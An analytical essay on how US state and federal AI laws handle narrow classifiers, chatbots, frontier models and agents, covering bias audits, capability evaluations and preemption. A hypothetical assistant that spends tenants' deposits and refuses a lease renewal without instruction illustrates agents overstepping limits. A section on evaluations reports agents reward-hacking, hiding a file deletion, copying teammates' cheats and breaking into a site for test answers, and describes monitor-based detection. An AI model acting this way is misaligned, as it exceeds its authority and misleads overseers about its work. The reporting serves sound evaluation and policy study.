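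A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which has applied since January 2026. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it does not address his point about smaller models. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law omits the earlier bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

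Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon, evading control, or committing a serious act such as a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. The drafters plainly had agents in mind, but only those that could cause harm on this scale.

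New York's amended RAISE Act is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. The second premise is false for these laws, as it is for the EU's chapter on general-purpose models.

### Laws on chatbots

Chatbot laws respond to a third set of harms, which arise in conversation. Polis signed Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, House Bill 26-1263, on 29 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's summary, operators must estimate users' ages, tell users that they are not talking to a person, and protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. They also need procedures for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and must report to the attorney general every year. Nobody may present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services.

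California and New York already had laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Both require operators to disclose that the companion is artificial and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's own operations. Narrow classifiers had little influence on these laws, as with the frontier laws.

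### A landlord's assistant

Suppose that in 2027 a landlord in Denver subscribes to a general-purpose assistant that can read files, send emails and operate accounting software. The supplier sells it for office work, and its use policy forbids using the output in decisions about housing. The landlord asks it to rank 80 applications for a flat and offers the flat to the top-ranked applicant.

Colorado's 2026 act covers the landlord's ranking of applicants because the ranking uses personal data and materially influences a decision about a residential lease. The act excludes technology that answers consumers' questions or generates content for them, but only if a use policy forbids consequential decisions and the technology is not "intended by a person" for one. The landlord is a person who intended it for such a decision, although a lawyer might argue that the phrase refers to the supplier.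 Either way, ranking applicants for a landlord is hardly the same as answering consumers' questions.

If the landlord had asked only for a summary of each application, the act would probably not apply, because it excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. This boundary is easy to understand but may be hard to defend. An applicant could lose the flat because a summary left out an excellent reference, even if the tool ranked no one.

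The landlord must tell applicants about the assistant beforehand and send the 79 unsuccessful ones an explanation within 30 days. Those applicants can correct wrong data and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer is supposed to understand the main factors behind the ranking. The maker of a tenant-scoring program could supply those factors, but the assistant's supplier owes the landlord no documents because it did not market or license the product for this purpose. The act also protects the supplier from liability for discrimination that results from such a use.

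A customer who ignores a supplier's exclusion is in a similar position under the EU act. The landlord's best option is probably to ignore the ranking and have someone read the disputed application from the beginning.

The 2024 act would have been more demanding. It exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees from impact assessments only if they met certain conditions, including using the system in ways the developer had disclosed as intended. This landlord did not use it that way, so it would have had to carry out a full assessment even if it had fewer than 50 employees.

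A few months later, the landlord tells the assistant to "keep the accounts in order". It misreads a bank statement, records a tenant as behind with the rent and, without being told to, emails a refusal to renew the lease. It then pays an overdue tax bill with $40,000 from the tenants' deposits, also without being told to.

Colorado's law on automated decisions probably covers the refusal, because it applies to an "action" as well as a decision about a person's access to housing. The tenant can demand an explanation and a human review even though no human made the original choice. The payment is less likely to be covered because, although it harms the tenants, it does not determine anyone's eligibility for a home.

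The laws on frontier models do not cover this case either. Taking $40,000 without permission resembles one of the acts on California's list, theft without meaningful human oversight, but the loss would have to be 25,000 times larger to reach the $1 billion threshold. The chatbot law would matter only in limited circumstances, for example if the assistant chatted with tenants without disclosing what it was, or if the supplier presented its bookkeeping as equivalent to a licensed accountant's.

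| What the assistant does | Colorado's decision law | Frontier-model laws | Colorado's chatbot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants | Covers it, mainly through duties on the landlord | Do not cover it | Does not cover it |
| Refuses to renew a lease | Probably covers it | Do not cover it | Does not cover it |
| Spends the deposits | Does not cover it | Loss far too small | Does not cover it |
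| Chats with tenants | Only if the chat affects a covered decision | Do not cover it | May require disclosure and safeguards |

Tenants could still recover their deposits under ordinary landlord-tenant law, and the landlord might have a claim against the supplier. But none of the three kinds of law requires anyone to limit the assistant's spending, keep a record of its payments, or test it before it gets access to a bank account.

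### Separate laws for the same product

These states have largely stopped imposing the same duties on all AI. Each law addresses a particular harm and has a trigger suited to it, such as an effect on a decision, an amount of computation or a conversation with the public. Colorado removed "AI" from the name and definition in its law on automated decisions, much as Williams and Winters recommended. Its legislators also considered a bill on location records from licence-plate readers, which named the technology directly. That bill failed, along with others on police access to identifying data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

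Some state law still treats AI as a single category. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to state in mass-layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI. An employer might wonder whether a shift-planning program counts. A broad category may be sensible here, because a worker loses as much whether the job goes to a simple program or an agent.

State laws are mostly divided by harm rather than by product, so several can apply to the landlord's assistant at once. This overlap means a landlord cannot escape the duty to explain a rejection by replacing a scoring program with a chatbot. But no state agency has to consider the assistant as a whole, and none of these laws covers its most ordinary failure as an agent, which is spending money it should not.

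That gap remains because none of the three kinds of law is designed to prevent small, unauthorised actions by agents. The single word "AI" is not to blame, since the three already use different definitions. A state could add a law requiring spending limits and activity logs for software that controls other people's money without changing any of its existing definitions.

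## Bias audits and capability evaluations

Legislators who wanted the Denver landlord's assistant tested before it got access to a bank account would have to choose a kind of test, and two are in common use. A bias audit measures whether a system's results differ between groups, such as men and women. A capability evaluation measures what a general-purpose model or agent can do, including dangerous things. Bias audits became a legal requirement when scoring programs were the main concern, so they are a good way to check the third premise, that AI rules presuppose measurable accuracy and stable behaviour.

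### What an audit of a narrow system presupposes

A warehouse company might buy a program that reads application forms and predicts whether each applicant would stay for a year. Wang and colleagues argue that audits of such programs rely on three features. The target is clear, since the auditor can compare the predictions with how long people stayed. The scope is bounded, because the program accepts one kind of form and returns one number. The result is repeatable, so another auditor with the same forms and measure should get the same figures.

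In their view, a general-purpose model has none of these features. Nobody trained it for the company's task, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions that often don't resemble the work people give models. Results on a real task also depend on the instructions and any fine-tuning. An evaluator who tests the model alone falls into what the paper calls the "framing trap", judging a technology without the organisation that uses it.

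The argument is strongest for a model that has not been given a specific task. Once a company tells a language model to pick the applicants most likely to stay, the model has the same target as a classifier built for that task, and an auditor can check its choices against the same employment records. The scope is also narrower if the company gives the model only application forms, but it is harder to make the results repeatable again.

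### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool if it is derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, produces a score, classification or recommendation, and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. This definition can include both a language model that recommends ten candidates and an old regression formula.

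The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for jobs, and a program selects 80 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

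American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied with Local Law 144, though it may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

The ratio is imprecise even for a program that never changes. If these 350 people are a sample of the applicants the program will meet in future, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.01, which is compatible with both severe discrimination and none. Missing answers can also distort the ratio, and published audits often lack demographic data. If another 50 women had left the question about sex blank and the program had selected five of them, the true rate for women would be 50/200, or 25%, and the ratio would be about 0.63.

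*Null Compliance* calls "disparate impact audit" a better name than "bias audit" because the law covers only one kind of bias and only race and gender. An audit need not examine age or disability. It also need not check whether the selected candidates are suited to the job, so a tool that chose candidates at random would still have impact ratios close to 1.

### Employers' compliance and the city's enforcement

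For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether a tool assists a decision enough for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that has wrongly decided its tool is exempt. Nearly all the published ratios exceeded 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results used the same discretion to publish nothing.

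Those findings date from the law's first year. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who reviews public bodies, published a later audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. It examined whether the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had an effective system for enforcing the law, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

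The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 instances may not involve 17 different companies, and a review of 32 companies cannot show how common violations are across the city. But because the department found so many fewer problems than the auditors did, it is probably missing many elsewhere.

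DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Without disclosure, applicants may not know that software rejected them, and so have no reason to complain.

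The audit made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has required notice since January 2026 when employers use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). That approach depends less on a single published number, but a person who suspects discrimination then has to find the evidence.

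### A language model in the same job

Suppose the employer replaces the scoring program with a language model and gives it the same 350 applications. With one instruction, the model happens to select 80 men and 45 women, as the scoring program did. Someone in the personnel department then rewrites the instruction, asking the model to list each applicant's relevant experience before it chooses. The model still selects 80 men, but now 54 women. The selection rate for women is 54/150, or 36%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

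The employer has crossed the four-fifths threshold without changing the model or the applicants. Both ratios are correct, but each describes one configuration, meaning a specific model version, instruction and settings. A supplier that advertised the model as "audited, ratio 0.90" would mislead any customer who wrote a different instruction.

A scoring program's ratio also depends on a setting, the score needed for an interview. An employer who lowers that score will select more people, and the groups may not gain equally. But an auditor can calculate the ratio at every possible threshold, whereas nobody can list every instruction an employer might write for a general-purpose model. An employer could also try 20 wordings, publish the audit of the one with the most favorable ratio and truthfully describe it as the wording in use.

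Experiments suggest that a model's measured bias can depend on the details in the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and several open ones to decide which job candidates to interview. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias. But when the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An auditor who tested the instruction without these details might have reported almost no bias in a system that discriminated in use.

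The CV-screening tests by Castleman and colleagues and by Chen and Xiao suggested that larger models may be more consistent than small ones, but these tests bear more on repeatability than on bias. Karvonen and Marks found their differences in large commercial models too. All the models tested are older than the best ones now on sale, so an employer would need to test its own.

The model version can also change without any decision by the employer. In mid-2026, the benchmark paper *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select test questions. By the time of the final tests, Google had retired that model and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Local Law 144 requires an audit only once a year, so an employer that had audited the older model in July could have been using a different one by the autumn, with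 a valid audit still on its website.

An agent raises a further problem because it may influence who applies. Suppose an agent searches a professional network and invites 210 men and 90 women to apply for a job, and all of them do. It then shortlists 42 of the men and 18 of the women. Each group has a selection rate of 20%, so the impact ratio is 1.0, even though the agent invited more than twice as many men. The audit starts with applicants, which was reasonable when software only sorted the applications an employer received. To compare the rates at which the agent invited men and women, an auditor would need a record of everyone it considered.

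### What capability evaluations measure

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model or agent a task, often in an isolated computer environment, and record whether it succeeds. The task might be to answer a question about virology, repair a program or break into a simulated network. Developers run many of these tests themselves, and the EU's code of practice commits its signatories to evaluating the most advanced models. Private companies and government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US standards agency NIST, also run such tests. Most public safety data still come from developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

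Wang and colleagues doubt that such tests can support regulation. They cite California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or enable critical harm. They object that harm also depends on users, the final product's design and the organisation that deploys it, none of which is visible in the model.

The objection is much stronger for some harms than for others. Nobody can predict from a model alone whether a warehouse company will reject too many female applicants. But as Schwab and colleagues point out, every product built on a model inherits its dangerous capabilities. A capability evaluation can therefore reveal a danger common to all those products, even if it cannot estimate how often that danger will lead to harm.

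A model's failure at a task is harder to interpret than its success, because the model may succeed with better tools or a longer time limit. Methods for testing agents are also still at an early stage. When several countries' AI institutes jointly tested agents in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, they focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores.

### Right once and right every time

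A model that succeeds on one attempt may fail on the next, and a single score doesn't show this. Kelly and colleagues at Google built their benchmark to measure consistency on easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture or following an instruction about the format of an answer. It has 544 questions in 136 groups. Each group contains one original question and three variants that change details such as names, word order or visual layout but require the same skill.

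The team gave 18 models six tries at each question. It used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer a question correctly on a single try, and the chance that it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The second measure is much stricter because one error in those 16 answers counts as a failure for the whole group.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a group correct |
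|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Some of the drop comes from requiring all 16 answers to be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent and spread evenly, it would meet that requirement about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong on nearly every try. An auditor would learn little about this model by repeating a question but could learn a good deal by rewording it.

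Other results also depended heavily on the wording. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question groups with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that variant, and 11 on the other three questions combined. A tester who had used only one of those three questions would have reported that nearly every model had the skill.

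The benchmark exaggerates how fragile models are in ordinary use. The team deliberately searched for weak spots, keeping only questions and variants on which at least one model had failed during preparation. The team also attributes 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, which matters little for a typical CV. On groups without images, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time. Individual human testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, and a recruiter reading the 200th application of the day may be less reliable.

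Many models let customers choose how much reasoning to pay for before the model answers. When the team reduced this setting from high to low, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1% overall, and from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. An employer that reads the published score and then chooses the low setting is relying on a test of a different configuration. The same is true of an employer that rewrites the instruction tested in a bias audit.

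### How often agents cheat

Agents sometimes appear to finish a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is checked, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often this happens. Gray Swan puts each agent through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

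GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among the 20 models tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These differences are large enough to matter when choosing an agent, but an average can hide whether the cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios. An agent that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have the same 8% rate as one that cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. The first agent might be safe for a company whose work never resembles those two scenarios.

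An agent's surroundings can also change how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six advanced models. The agents shared a record of their work. When the record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

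Vaid also found that agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat most of the time in a group. A low cheating rate for a single agent is therefore weak evidence of how 50 of them will behave on a company's shared project. Like the impact ratio, the cheating rate describes a particular configuration, which here includes the other agents.

Cheating can also distort evaluations of other abilities. NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test by finding information, such as a published answer, that it would not have in the situation the test imitates. The agent may then look more capable than it is. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, so their attempt to cheat was itself a serious attack.

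UK AISI, the British institute, looks for such behaviour by using another language model to read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions. It checked this monitor against examples that people had identified, but warns that the monitor may miss some cheating, so the institute's figures are minimum estimates.

### Why neither test can replace the other

An employer's impact ratio could be 0.75 even if a capability evaluation showed that the model it uses understands CVs, follows instructions and rarely cheats. The ratio depends on who applies for the job, what the employer asks for and how many people it selects, and general benchmarks include none of these. The Gray Swan tracker has a risk area for bias, and one of its benchmarks concerns ideological bias, but a test of a model's political leanings is very weak evidence of whether an employer interviews enough women.

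The bias audit, in turn, could give the employer's agent a ratio of 1.0 even if the agent had deleted late applications or sent candidates' addresses to a stranger, as long as this affected men and women equally. An employer that uses an agent for recruitment needs evidence about both bias and the agent's other behavior, and needs to collect much of it with its own instructions and tools.

### What California asks of auditors

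On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which regulates the people who conduct AI audits. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors it recognises as experts in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. An auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

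The law uses one definition of AI, close to the OECD's, so the same scheme covers a CV classifier, a chatbot and an agent. The broad definition does less harm than it might because the law prescribes no measure comparable to the impact ratio. An organisation could propose measuring selection rates for a hiring tool and attempted break-ins for an agent. The agency must also review its criteria regularly and consider how well an organisation can assess a system "in operation", which could include the employer's own instructions. But this flexibility means that two organisations might test the same agent in ways that nobody can compare.

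The larger weakness is that the scheme is voluntary. The law states that it does not require anyone to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit before developing or deploying AI. It is therefore not a compliance requirement for companies that develop or use AI, although Mills calls it one. Companies do have some reason to commission an audit, because in a lawsuit over harm, one that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

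Legislators considered a more ambitious scheme. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) summarises a January version that would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. A later version, described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, also counted an assessment under an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit. The final law has no commission, and it defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could find that those controls work well without learning much about what the agent does.

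Under a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit in California must be registered with the state from 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must follow rules on independence and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job there for a year after the audit.

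The bill's official summaries also suggest that legislators' concerns shifted. Early summaries quoted California's definition of an automated decision system, which produces a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgement. The final summary omits that definition and describes the state's law on frontier models. This is modest evidence that the second premise, that drafters had narrow systems in mind, does not hold for the newest audit laws.

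Stricter rules may follow. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans. Mills expects these plans to include external evaluators, independent verification of developers' safety frameworks and wider reporting of incidents in which people lose control of an AI system.

### Standards for classifiers and for companies

When a law does not supply an audit method, an auditor would look for one in technical standards. Some international standards assume a narrow system. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers the performance of machine-learning classifiers, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers unwanted bias in classification and regression tasks. An auditor can apply them to a language model that answers "interview" or "reject", because that output is a classification. They are much less helpful for auditing an agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and adapts to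 their replies.

Other standards avoid the problem by setting requirements for the organisation instead of the AI system. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets out how a company should manage AI, including its policies, risk assessments and responsibilities. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it. These standards can apply to any kind of AI because they do not require a particular result. A certificate shows that the company has a process for finding discrimination, but not whether its hiring agent discriminates.

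Europe's standards for the AI Act may eventually be more specific, but most of them are unfinished, and the one on accuracy sets no minimum score.

### Weak duties or the wrong category

New York's Local Law 144 worked badly even for the kind of software it was designed for. Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied, applicants often didn't know about the software, and the city missed violations. These failures are an objection to the argument about general-purpose systems, because they had nothing to do with language models and a separate legal category for agents would not correct them.

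The objection holds for most of the law's record so far. A legislator with limited time would do better to require employers to register their tools, and to give inspectors access to selection data, than to debate the definition of AI. But the problem with configurations would remain even if every employer in New York published an honest audit on time. Applicants could learn something useful about a scoring program that stayed the same all year, but much less about a language model whose instruction changed in the second week.

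Pooled data create a similar difficulty. The city's rules let some employers rely on an audit that combines data from several users of the same tool. Pooling reduces the uncertainty from small numbers of applicants, and it makes sense if the employers all use the tool in the same way. But if each employer writes its own instruction, the combined ratio may not describe any of them.

Legislators could deal with much of this by changing when an audit is due. An employer could keep a fixed set of past applications and run them through the model again whenever it changed the instruction, the settings or the version. It could also test 20 reasonable wordings of the instruction and publish the range of ratios, which would make it harder to pick the most flattering one. In this respect a general-purpose model is easier to audit than the recruiters it replaces, because it can easily do the 7,000 readings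 that 350 applications would require, and a panel of recruiters could not.

Such a duty would also have to apply to the supplier. An employer that runs a scoring program on its own computers can keep the audited version indefinitely, but one that rents a language model over the internet can't rerun a test on a version the supplier has withdrawn. The supplier would therefore have to keep that version available or warn customers in time to audit its replacement.

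## How a single AI label can weaken rules on narrow systems

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have suspended New York City's bias audits, along with most other state and local rules on AI, for ten years. Critics of a single AI category usually complain that rules made for narrow systems fit agents badly. The category can also weaken rules on narrow systems, when politicians oppose regulating scoring programs and face matchers for reasons that mainly concern advanced models, such as an international race for AI dominance.

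### The proposed ten-year halt

The proposed moratorium on state AI regulation was a small part of a budget bill that the House passed by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. It would have stopped states and their subdivisions, such as cities, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as quoted by DLA Piper.

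According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, the bill defined an automated decision system as "any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics ..." that issued a "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" and materially influenced or replaced a human decision.

New York City's audit law defines hiring tools in words very similar to the federal bill's. This broad definition makes old regression formulas subject to the city's audit. In the federal bill, the same breadth would have removed state rules on those formulas, although a regression formula for credit scores has little to do with which country builds the most advanced AI.

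Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) warned that the halt would override laws already in force in five states, including California, Illinois and Utah, and over a thousand bills that state legislatures were still considering. Besides New York City's audits and Colorado's 2024 act, it would probably have reached several older laws on narrow systems:

- Illinois's law on video interviews, in force since 2020, which requires employers to get applicants' consent before AI analyses their recordings.
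- Maryland's law of 2020, under which an employer needs an applicant's consent to use face recognition in a job interview.
- Colorado's law of 2021 against unfair discrimination through insurers' algorithms and predictive models.

The bill exempted generally applicable laws, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) notes. A rejected applicant could therefore still have sued for discrimination, but the employer would no longer have had to disclose that it had used software in the decision.

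Senate rules require budget bills to deal with fiscal matters, and The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) reported doubts that a halt to state AI laws qualified. A revised Senate version from June made the halt a condition of receiving federal broadband money, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Senators later tied the halt more closely to $500 million of new funding, but the Center for American Progress (2025) argued that the text still put the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at risk.

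Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, then co-sponsored a five-year compromise but later opposed it. She said it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and wanted federal laws on children's safety and online privacy first. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the halt (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). An attempt to add the halt to a defence bill later that year also failed.

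Blackburn's stated reasons had little to do with credit scores or hiring software, but her change of mind helped protect the rules on both. Although the breadth of the "AI" category put those rules at risk, it also meant that people who were mainly worried about something else helped defend them.

### The order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Its stated aim is to sustain America's "global AI dominance" through a national policy that burdens companies as little as possible. In the order, Trump complains of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some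 broadband funds.

The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act on decisions about jobs, loans and housing, even though California had passed its law on frontier models less than three months earlier. The California law applies directly to companies competing to build the most advanced AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) explains that the order suggested Colorado's act could "force AI models to produce false results". The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

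### The FTC's proposal of July 2026

The FTC (2026) published a proposed policy statement on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote. In it, the FTC argues that companies lead people to expect accurate answers from AI, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another goal may be deceiving them. The FTC does not count ordinary errors caused by technical limits as deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, connected the policy with Trump's goal of global dominance in AI.

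By then Colorado had already repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC acknowledged this in a footnote, calling the law "materially revised" but maintaining that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC's remaining concern is that an AI company could be liable when a customer's use of its product discriminates. But that liability comes from ordinary discrimination law, so the objection would apply to much of civil rights law even if Colorado had never passed an AI act.

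Colorado removed "AI" from the law's definitions, but the FTC still called it an AI law, and the 2025 halt had covered automated decision systems by name. Some campaigners recommend more exact terms. These may make a law clearer, but they offer little protection if the federal government wants to override it.

### One idea of accuracy for every system

*US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) describes the proposal as a policy on chatbots whose answers reflect "ideological objectives". One of the FTC's examples is a model that alters facts to correct what its developer considers historical injustices. This worry is reasonable for a chatbot that answers history questions, but Colorado's law concerns decisions about who gets a flat or a loan.

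In joint comments, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) point out that the FTC calls AI "an umbrella term covering a universe of different tools" but hardly considers how accuracy differs between them. They argue that accuracy is clear for a medical classifier with labelled data and less clear for a program that evaluates job applications. They call the concept of accuracy incoherent for a language model's behaviour as a whole, because many questions have no single correct answer.

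The FTC's theory assumes that removing bias makes a system less accurate. A developer could measure any such loss, most easily in the narrow systems the FTC discusses least. Suppose a lender's program correctly predicts repayment or default for 8,500 of 10,000 past borrowers. The developer removes postcodes, which are closely related to race. If the program is then right about 8,480, its accuracy has fallen by 0.2 percentage points, and the developer can tell customers so. If it is right about 8,520, removing the bias has made it more accurate.

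The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and 20 other attorneys general (2026) cite iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over a tool that rejected applicants above a certain age. Removing an age limit does not make a hiring tool worse at recognising good teachers. The attorneys general call the tool AI, although a program that only enforces an age limit is closer to a spreadsheet than to a language model. The flexibility of the label "AI" also benefits opponents of the FTC's proposal.

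The legal theory is weak as well. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer, points out that a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing what it had done to its system. No court has tested the theory, and the attorneys general argue that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides state law.

The AI label is only one reason for the pressure on these laws. In a separate policy statement, the FTC rejects disparate-impact analysis, which looks for practices that disadvantage a group even if nobody intended it, because "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". That objection applies as much to a bank manager's paper checklist as to a scoring program. An administration that holds this view would probably have opposed Colorado's 2024 act even without the AI label. With the label, it also had an argument about dominance and a task force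 that was required to look for state AI laws to challenge.

### Where federal override stands

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. The executive order directs federal agencies, the White House asked Congress in a March 2026 framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the FTC's statement is still a proposal. Noah Kenney, a consultant quoted in Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), describes the proposal's effect as "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". Such pressure can still influence, for example, a legislator deciding whether to pursue a bill that might draw a federal lawsuit.

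The leading bill in Congress is much narrower than the 2025 halt. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft concerned laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

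Their FRONTIER Act would bar "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that the act would preserve generally applicable law, protections for minors, state purchasing rules and rules for deployers and users. New York City's audits would probably survive, because the duty to audit falls on employers.

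However, a company that builds tenant-scoring software is also an AI developer in the ordinary sense. If courts read the term that broadly, the bill could prevent a state from requiring such a company to disclose its product's risks. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", a partial solution under which state laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force. Someone would then have to decide which laws are more protective, which is hard when one law requires an audit and another requires an explanation.

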